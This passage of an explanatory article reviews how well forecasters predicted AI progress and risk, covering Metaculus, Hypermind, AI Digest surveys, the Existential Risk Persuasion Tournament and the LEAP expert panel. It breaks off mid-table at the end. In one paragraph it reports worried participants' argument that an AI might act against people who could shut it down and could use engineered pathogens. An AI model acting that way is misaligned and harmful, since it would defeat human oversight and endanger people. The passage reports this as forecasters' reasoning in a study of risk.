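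Overall accuracy was poor. Prieto used the log score, which is higher when a forecast places more probability close to the true value and zero when it spreads probability evenly over the permitted range. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus, and it did worse than the even spread on about 30% of the questions.

The number of forecasters on a question made no difference to accuracy, but every question had at least about 25, which may already be enough. Accuracy didn't fall with longer horizons either, but the resolved questions had all closed between four months and about two years before their outcomes. The tournament's questions with the longest horizons had not yet resolved.

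In an earlier, smaller round, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. Eleven questions are too few to tell whether these forecasters were better or their questions were easier.

### Metaculus's analysis of its own record

In March 2023, an outside analyst calculated that the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.237 on a set of yes-or-no questions about AI, close to the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Metaculus replied by scoring two combined forecasts on all 152 of its resolved AI questions. The community prediction is a median that favours recent forecasts. The Metaculus prediction also gives more weight to people with good records and makes the result more extreme.

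| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecaster with no knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of quantities. It treats a forecast of a benchmark score as a series of yes-or-no forecasts (will it be below 1%, below 2%, and so on) and averages their Brier scores. A lower CRPS is better. A forecaster with no knowledge would spread probability evenly over the range.

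Metaculus argued that 0.207 was a respectable score for hard questions. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 30% chance still has an expected score of 0.21. Metaculus also simulated random outcomes for the 64 questions, assuming that its community predictions were perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is therefore compatible with good calibration, but even well-calibrated forecasts are little help to a planner if most of them are near 50%.

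Prieto's less favourable verdict on the numerical questions comes partly from the choice of score. Suppose a benchmark runs from 0 to 100, and a forecaster is certain that the result will fall between 57 and 58, with every value in that range equally likely. If the result is 59, the forecaster's CRPS is 0.013, far better than the 0.091 for an even spread from 0 to 100. The log score is infinitely bad, because the forecaster gave the true value zero probability. The crowd tends to bunch its probability around the current record, which the log score therefore penalises heavily and CRPS only lightly.

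In the table, extremizing and weighting improved the yes-or-no forecasts but slightly worsened the numerical ones. According to Metaculus, the crowd was already overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and extremizing made it more so.

The analyses also measured different things. Prieto scored the last forecast before each question closed, while Metaculus averaged the scores over each question's life. Metaculus compared the crowd with a forecaster who knows nothing, and Prieto also compared AI questions with Metaculus questions on other subjects. Both found that the crowd knew something about AI but did worse on it than on most other subjects. Neither compared the crowd with a line drawn through past benchmark scores, which is a serious gap because such a line is easy to draw.

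### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts on Hypermind

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to forecast progress on four benchmarks. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first of these dates was five months before the release of ChatGPT.

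| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classifying images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

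The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 52% in June 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast. The language model Minerva nearly reached that level three years early, raising the record from about 7% to 50.3%. Its developers published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the first-year question resolved. Had the question resolved a day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic.

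If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals would miss two or more outcomes about 5% of the time, so the number of misses alone is suspicious but not conclusive. The size of a miss can be much stronger evidence. If one forecaster had given MATH scores of 50% or more a one-in-a-thousand chance and another had given them a one-in-twenty chance, the actual outcome would have been fifty times as likely under the second forecast. That would be a good reason to widen the first forecaster's ranges on similar questions, though a single result inside an interval would not have proved that the forecaster was calibrated.

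The ranges were narrow partly because the website limited how widely people could spread their probability. The rewards were also small, at about $20 per question for an average participant. But neither problem explains the whole error. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, and its members used a tool without the limit. A score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they thought reaching that score would probably take more than four years.

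After that failure, Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023, and Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared them with those of the crowds. The record on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the record on MMLU reached 86.4%, at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better still. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where their median in July 2022 was 72.5% and the outcome fell far outside their range. They had an extra month of information, and Steinhardt had already said in public that their estimate looked too low. (Steinhardt ranked the experts and superforecasters of a separate 2022 tournament between Metaculus and Hypermind.)

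The MMLU record came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had tested long before its release. A participant in the Hypermind contest later commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. Forecasters of AI benchmarks are often trying to predict results that a company already has.

Steinhardt had also published the reasons for the forecasts, so readers could check whether the forecasts were right for the reasons given. For MATH, Steinhardt had listed likely sources of improvement and estimated how many points each might add. In hindsight, Steinhardt attributed about 11 points to a larger model with better and longer training, and eight to a further round of training on worked solutions. The list had included most of the actual sources, but Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models usually learn from more data, and that a new model can be worse than the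 old one in some respects. Steinhardt acknowledged that two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill. The published reasoning strengthens that evidence a little.

MATH soon stopped being a useful forecasting target. By early 2025, leading systems scored above 97% on a 500-problem selection from it. The August 2021 forecast for June 2025 had been 52%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran its survey with researchers from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where a set of AI indicators would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, helped analyse the results.

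Most respondents had come through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, whereas the median researcher in the large 2023 survey gave 2047 for a similar event. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

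| Benchmark | Task | Score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
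| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which every score rose by at least 25 points or, on RE-Bench, nearly doubled. Respondents' ranges were also about as wide as they should have been, at least among the third or so who gave any. (For OSWorld, Epoch AI later raised the outcome from 66.3%, so the share in the last column may be too high.)

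The forecast that looks best, on FrontierMath, was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that this score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered before the announcement. Epoch AI found that those who answered later predicted a higher score than the final figure. The overall median of 40% combined forecasts that were much too low with a larger number that were somewhat too high. Metaculus ran the same questions on its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* pages, where fifteen forecasters had an estimate of 65.7% in early 2025.

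Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test, and Epoch AI looked for the reasons in their written comments. Some had assumed the tasks were too hard for rapid progress. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking results would attract scrutiny. The organisers had also given 35% as the record, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

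#### Revenue and public concern

Respondents were furthest off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a month's revenue times twelve) was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey form's starting figure of $4.7 billion was again out of date, because it relied on an August estimate for OpenAI. Epoch AI put the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would still have given only about $19 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals included the outcome, the lowest share for any question.

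In the earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks and, if anything, too optimistic about economic indicators. In 2025 a different crowd was about right on benchmarks and much too cautious about revenue. Shifting all the forecasts in one direction by the same amount would therefore not have corrected both sets.

Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to tell Gallup that computers or advancing technology was the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

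#### OpenAI's risk ratings

The survey's organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise the ratings it gave its own models for four kinds of danger. To answer, respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as what its models could do.

| Type of risk | Rating in the question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |
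| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High or higher | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High or higher | 40% | Unresolved |

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the rating system, and the new one stopped rating persuasion and redefined the category that included biological weapons. The next month, AI Digest said it would be unable to resolve either question. The organisers eventually resolved the weapons question as Yes. Epoch AI explained that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard, which a model could meet by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a weapon.

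With the weapons question included, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without it, the average is 0.14. Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated the risk. The respondents' comments support this, since many had argued that models would give non-experts little help. The forecast probability alone doesn't support it, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often.

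#### What the scores imply about longer timelines

The 2025 benchmark results give no reason to prefer a forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 2030 to a later one. Respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it by then, and in Epoch AI's figures slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. This limits what can be inferred from the respondents' overall accuracy. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* infers that the world is "naively" on track for 2030, because the respondents were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date.

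One explanation is that people with different timelines may expect similar benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. Someone can expect AI to score 90% on a programming test next year and still think it will take decades to replace programmers, because real projects are messier than test problems. Accurate benchmark forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

### Early results for 2026

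AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran another survey in January 2026. It again covered benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and added "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up people's work. The organisers can't resolve the forecasts until the year ends, but other forecasts on some of the same subjects have already proved wrong.

The clearest case is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of especially hard math problems. Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* copies the survey's question. In February, its 24 traders thought the year's best score would most likely be between 60% and 70%, and they gave a score of 80% or more about a 13% chance. By June, traders in another Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, gave a score of 80% or more a 98.9% chance.

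People who follow AI closely were surprised too. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisited mid-January predictions about METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that AI completes half the time. By early March, the full-year forecast already looked clearly too low. The survey's co-organisers wrote in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI systems' progress in programming over the previous three to five months had been faster than they expected.

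Early results like these are skewed towards underestimates because a forecast of the year's best score can prove too low as soon as a system beats it, but can't prove too high until the year ends. Nearly all the errors known by mid-year will therefore be underestimates, even if the full set of forecasts turns out to be balanced.

Forecasts of how much AI speeds up programmers will be harder to judge. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that found AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, and an April survey of Anthropic staff in which the average estimate was 4 times as fast. METR believed its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff may have overestimated their own speedup. A forecast that AI would double programmers' speed could be far too high or far too low, depending on which measure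 the question uses.

### Why many questions can amount to few tests

All three projects involved many questions about one technology, and such forecasts tend to be right or wrong together. A training method that raises scores in mathematics will probably raise them in programming and cybersecurity too. Epoch AI notes that models that do well on one of the 2025 survey's five benchmarks generally do well on the others, perhaps because all five depend on the same general ability.

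Suppose a forecaster answers 40 yes-or-no questions about next year's models and gives each a 30% chance of Yes. If the outcomes were independent, about 12 would resolve Yes, and the chance of 20 or more would be less than 1%. Now suppose the outcomes all depend on whether a new training method works, which has a 25% chance. Each question has a 75% chance of Yes if the method works and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance for each question is still 30% (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.30), so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

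But the forecaster will typically see about 30 Yes outcomes if the method works and about six if it fails, so after one year they will almost always look far too cautious or far too bold.

Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size. For n questions in which every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In the example, r is about 0.32 because the training method accounts for 0.0675 of each outcome's variance of 0.21. The 40 questions test calibration about as well as three independent questions would, and 400 would do barely better.

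The scored projects have the same problem to some degree, though nobody knows their values of r. The 69 questions in the Metaculus tournament tracked only 30 quantities, 25 of them at two or three dates. Some of the periods overlapped, so a low number of research papers in 2021 also lowered the totals for the two years to February 2023. Prieto's tests treated all 69 questions as independent evidence, so they probably overstated the certainty that the categories differed.

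Correlation also weakens Metaculus's simulation, which assumed that the 64 yes-or-no questions resolved independently. Luck can move the total score much further when outcomes are correlated, so a score of 0.207 is weaker evidence of poor forecasting or of skill in beating 0.25.

The 2025 survey had 421 respondents, which makes the median more stable, but they were all forecasting the same year. AI Digest found that most of their answers were positively correlated, so someone who expected a high score on one benchmark tended to expect high values on other questions. A leaderboard for a single year therefore partly ranks people by how optimistic they were about AI. Respondents whose optimism happened to match that year's pace of progress would have finished near the top, whatever their skill.

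Organisers can reduce the problem by grouping questions that share a cause and weighting each group as a single question, much as Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did with related contracts on Polymarket. Organisers can also ask the same questions every year. Ten questions in each of four years should be a better test than 40 questions in one year, because forecasters in the second year will already know about any breakthrough in the first.

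## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first results

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants made forecasts that can be checked within months, such as next year's benchmark scores, and forecasts that can't be judged for decades, such as the probability of human extinction by 2100. They also tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to lead, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or long-run risk in general.

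The institute's research director, the economist Ezra Karger, explains why the tournament was held in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had published a table of personal estimates, including a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI over about a century, and people often cited it because nobody had surveyed experts systematically. Existing forecasts were also hard to compare because "AI risk" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years and extinction as a population below 5,000.

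### Design and rewards

Participants first forecast alone and then discussed the questions in teams. Superforecasters and experts began to argue with each other only in the later part of the four-stage process. Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The tournament had 172 questions, apparently counting each date separately, because Peter McCluskey, a participant, counted 59. According to McCluskey's account, quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of them.

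The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written explanations, and wanted ones that would make other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave experts with strong arguments a financial reason to share them.

### Months of debate without agreement

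The table shows the median forecasts of AI risk from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, which Hadshar reports in a summary written with the institute. (The summary gives the sizes of the two groups the wrong way round, as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.)

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
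| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Morris, also writing with the institute, reports that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the most divisive questions, although the organisers had expected discussion to bring the two groups together. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most didn't.

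Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

In the teams' written summaries, those who thought extinction unlikely stressed how hard it would be to kill almost everyone, including people in remote places who would pose no threat to an AI. They expected humans to defend themselves, and pointed out that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed. Those who were more worried replied that an AI would have many possible means, such as engineered pathogens, and might need to succeed only once. They also argued that it could have a reason to act against people who might shut it down, and that safety research was advancing more slowly than AI. The difficulty of killing almost everyone is a much stronger argument against extinction than against a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which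 helps explain why superforecasters' estimates for the two events differ by a factor of more than five. But experts' estimates also differ by a factor of four, so the argument explains little of the gap between the groups.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive account for only a small part of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arise by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or would transform the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered.) The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times as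 high after it.

McCluskey blamed the quality of the discussion. It was spread over too many questions, and none of the experts McCluskey met seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see the case against that view.

The institute later tested whether a better discussion would reduce the disagreement. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and another that put it at about 0.1%. Karger says in the 80,000 Hours interview that they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly converged. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the first group giving a wider set of disasters a 40% chance and the second giving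 it 30%. A large part of their dispute was therefore about when disaster might happen, though the wider definition may also have narrowed the gap.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The second finding is the better evidence, because the first would also be expected from people who sincerely believe that AI is fairly harmless now and will become dangerous as it improves.

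How the institute recruited its experts probably widened the initial gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement treat AI risk as a priority. This doesn't explain why arguing didn't change the groups' minds.

Some doubt also remains about what the smallest numbers mean. Morris notes that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until asked to think about it, and then overestimate its chances. In the institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, which used odds and different examples. Superforecasters should be less swayed by wording, but nobody has shown that they can reliably tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.0001%.

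### Reciprocal scoring

Ordinary tournaments reward forecasters once the answer is known, which is too late to motivate anyone when the question is about 2100. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing people with good forecasting records into two separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

Suppose the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the penalty is the squared distance from the other group's median in percentage points. If that median is 4%, a forecaster who wrote 5% loses 1 point and a forecaster who wrote 10% loses 36. The organiser can calculate these penalties as soon as both groups have submitted their forecasts.

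Whether the rule rewards honest thought depends on what forecasters expect of the other group. Suppose a forecaster studies the question for a week and arrives at 6%. If they expect the others to be just as diligent and to find the same evidence, 6% is also their best guess at the others' median, so the rule rewards them for doing the work and reporting the result.

Now suppose the week's study leads them to 20%, because of an argument they find convincing. They think there is a 30% chance that the other group will be convinced too and settle on 20%, and a 70% chance that it will settle on 2%. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the average of these possibilities:

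0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4%

Its expected penalty is 68 points, compared with 227 for the honest answer of 20%. In this case, forecasters can expect a better score if they hide most of what they believe.

Forecasters may also expect one another to be lazy. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people must estimate the number of deaths from pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They can write zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any answer wins if everyone chooses it. If they all know that at least one person will do the modelling, the other two must do it too in order to win. This solution assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same number. That is fair for some questions but not for AI risk, where people worked for months and ended up with very different estimates.

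Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find, so that evidence doesn't stay with one person. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of coming across an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that all of them miss it. A forecaster who has read it can then assume that the other team knows about it too. But sharing evidence helps only if people accept it, and in the tournament, superforecasters had heard the experts' arguments and remained unconvinced.

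Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told the first group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the actual outcomes, the second that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third that prizes would be drawn by lot. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their middle estimates, and both did better than the third. When the researchers scored the whole range that each person gave, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

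This is good evidence that trying to match skilled forecasters can make people work as hard as trying to match reality, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, points out that the experiment was closer to a method that scores people against an outside estimate, because the superforecasters on the panel were trying to predict the facts rather than other people's forecasts. They were also forecasting less than a month ahead, on subjects with plenty of data.

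The XPT's organisers changed the rule by asking participants to give their own forecasts and, separately, to predict what the experts and superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score depended only on the predictions of others' forecasts, so participants could state an unusual view without lowering their score, but they gained nothing directly if that view proved right.

People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among AI experts in the top fifth, compared with 3% among all AI experts, and 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that these forecasts would deserve more weight if people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting the future, which is plausible but unproven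 over such long periods.

There are reasons to be cautious about doing so. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known; the two groups predicted experts about equally well. People also often assume that others think as they do, so a person whose opinion happens to be common will get a good score with little effort. Giving that person extra weight would count the common opinion twice.

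### The accuracy study of September 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's report on them found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve. It comes from its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

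| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In each row, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, all four happening would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to a single event, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. The experts were also surprised, since they gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%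 and all four happened.

The gap between the groups was not obvious beforehand. The tournament's original report, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, found little or no difference between their 2030 forecasts for the three benchmarks. Two groups can have similar middle estimates and still disagree about the chance of an unusually fast result.

The teams' explanations for another question show some of the reasoning behind the low forecasts. Hadshar reports in a companion analysis that the superforecasters' median for the cost of computing in the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. By July 2023, a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. Some forecasters had argued that costs had been stuck near $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting their budgets. Others wondered whether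 the recent spending was "just researchers showing off". Each argument had some basis in 2022, but together they led people to expect training costs to stop rising, when they went on to rise much further.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts' lead on AI did not carry over to climate technology, where both groups expected too much and the experts expected more. Superforecasters thought plants for removing carbon dioxide from the air would capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, experts thought 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the experts gave the more optimistic forecasts of technology in both fields, and this helped them in one and hurt them in the other. (They were largely different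 experts, so this may be a coincidence.)

Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the assumption of no change but not the extended trend.

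### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The institute had hoped that the early results would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any of the risks by 2100. As a group, the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

Skill may still matter for judging long-run risk, because a score based on 38 questions measures it only roughly. Suppose that only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected differences in ability and the rest was luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between ability and beliefs about risk would then appear as about 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone often produces a correlation nearly that large. The study can therefore rule out a strong relationship between measured accuracy and beliefs, but it could easily have missed a moderate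 relationship between ability and beliefs.

The mixture of subjects adds to the problem, because someone who judged AI well and hydrogen prices badly could get an average score, although the AI judgment seems more relevant to AI risk. Using the AI questions alone would leave only a few closely related outcomes. When an unlikely event does not occur, the result hardly distinguishes a forecaster who gave it 0.1% from one who gave it 3%.

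Even a perfect measure of short-run skill might not settle the argument, since short-run expectations and long-run views do not always match, as AI Digest's 2025 survey showed. In a companion analysis, Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into a model from Epoch AI, which estimates when AI will become transformative, meaning that world output in a single year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The model gave a 53% chance of this by 2070 with the superforecasters' forecasts and 65% with the experts'. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. Participants evidently did not believe that more computing and better algorithms would change the economy in the way assumed in the model.

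This limits how much the AI results should change the superforecasters' views. They underestimated the speed of progress, so they have reason to expect advanced AI sooner. But by their answers, even certainty that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 only to about 1%, still below the 2% that the AI experts gave without that assumption. To go higher, they would have to change their minds about what such systems would do, and a score on a mathematics test is little evidence of that.

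Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence for the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% over the experts' 3%, because survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the lower figure.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A Yes would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI timelines, since it is nine times as likely under the experts' forecast. A No would support the superforecasters' view only slightly, since it is only about 1.09 times as likely under their forecast as under the experts'.

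## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people questions about AI roughly once a month. It began in June 2025, and the institute plans to run it for at least three years. LEAP has many more AI specialists than the XPT had and regularly adds questions that resolve within a year or two, so it could eventually show who forecasts AI well. So far, its panelists have badly underestimated several kinds of technical progress.

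### Who is on the panel

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They drew up lists of highly cited AI researchers and authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

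Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the lists took part. Participants were more likely than those invited to have ties to effective altruism (28% versus 14%) and less likely to work at a leading AI company (8% versus 18%). The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to experts from underrepresented groups, which barely changed the results. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the institute records. If the company researchers who expect the fastest progress are too busy for surveys, giving their colleagues more weight won't make up for the missing opinions.

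Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters receive $1,000, with prizes for accuracy on top. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The number of experts who finished a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third.

### How a wave works

Each wave has five or six questions on a theme, such as robotics, science or how well AI can forecast. For some questions, panelists give a probability. For quantities, they usually estimate the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They see the resolution criteria and a recent figure before they answer, and they explain their reasoning. The institute gives prizes for the best explanations but keeps its marking criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their explanations to them.

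In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the LEAP paper, explains his forecast of the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide. The institute gave a starting figure of 0.27% for late 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He then imagined that he had been wrong and looked for likely causes, such as a serious accident followed by tighter regulation. The median expert forecast was 7.3% for 2027, more than three times Mayland's, and 20% for 2030, close to his.

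LEAP panelists answer each question once, whereas Delphi panelists revise their answers after seeing the group's reasons. A LEAP median is therefore a cleaner record of what experts believed at the time, but if one panelist notices a fact that everyone else has missed, the others can't use it in their forecasts. Panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's when the institute publishes the results. The institute does repeat a few questions many months later to find out how opinions have changed.

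Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the spread in the forecasts comes from disagreement. They added up two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 10. The experts' own uncertainty contributes (25 + 100) / 2 = 62.5 to the total variance. Their forecasts are each 10 points from the average of 20%, so disagreement contributes 100, or 62% of the total. On the panel's real questions, disagreement accounted for 51%, so a policymaker who consulted a single typical expert would see only about half of the variance.

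The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. As a group, experts expected slightly more progress than superforecasters and considerably more than the public. They expected much less than the heads of leading AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI by dates between 2026 and 2029.

### Forecasts of benchmarks and AI use

Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with what happened. Three of the four outcomes in the table come from his *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), and the fourth comes from the institute.

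| Quantity | Panel's forecast | Outcome |
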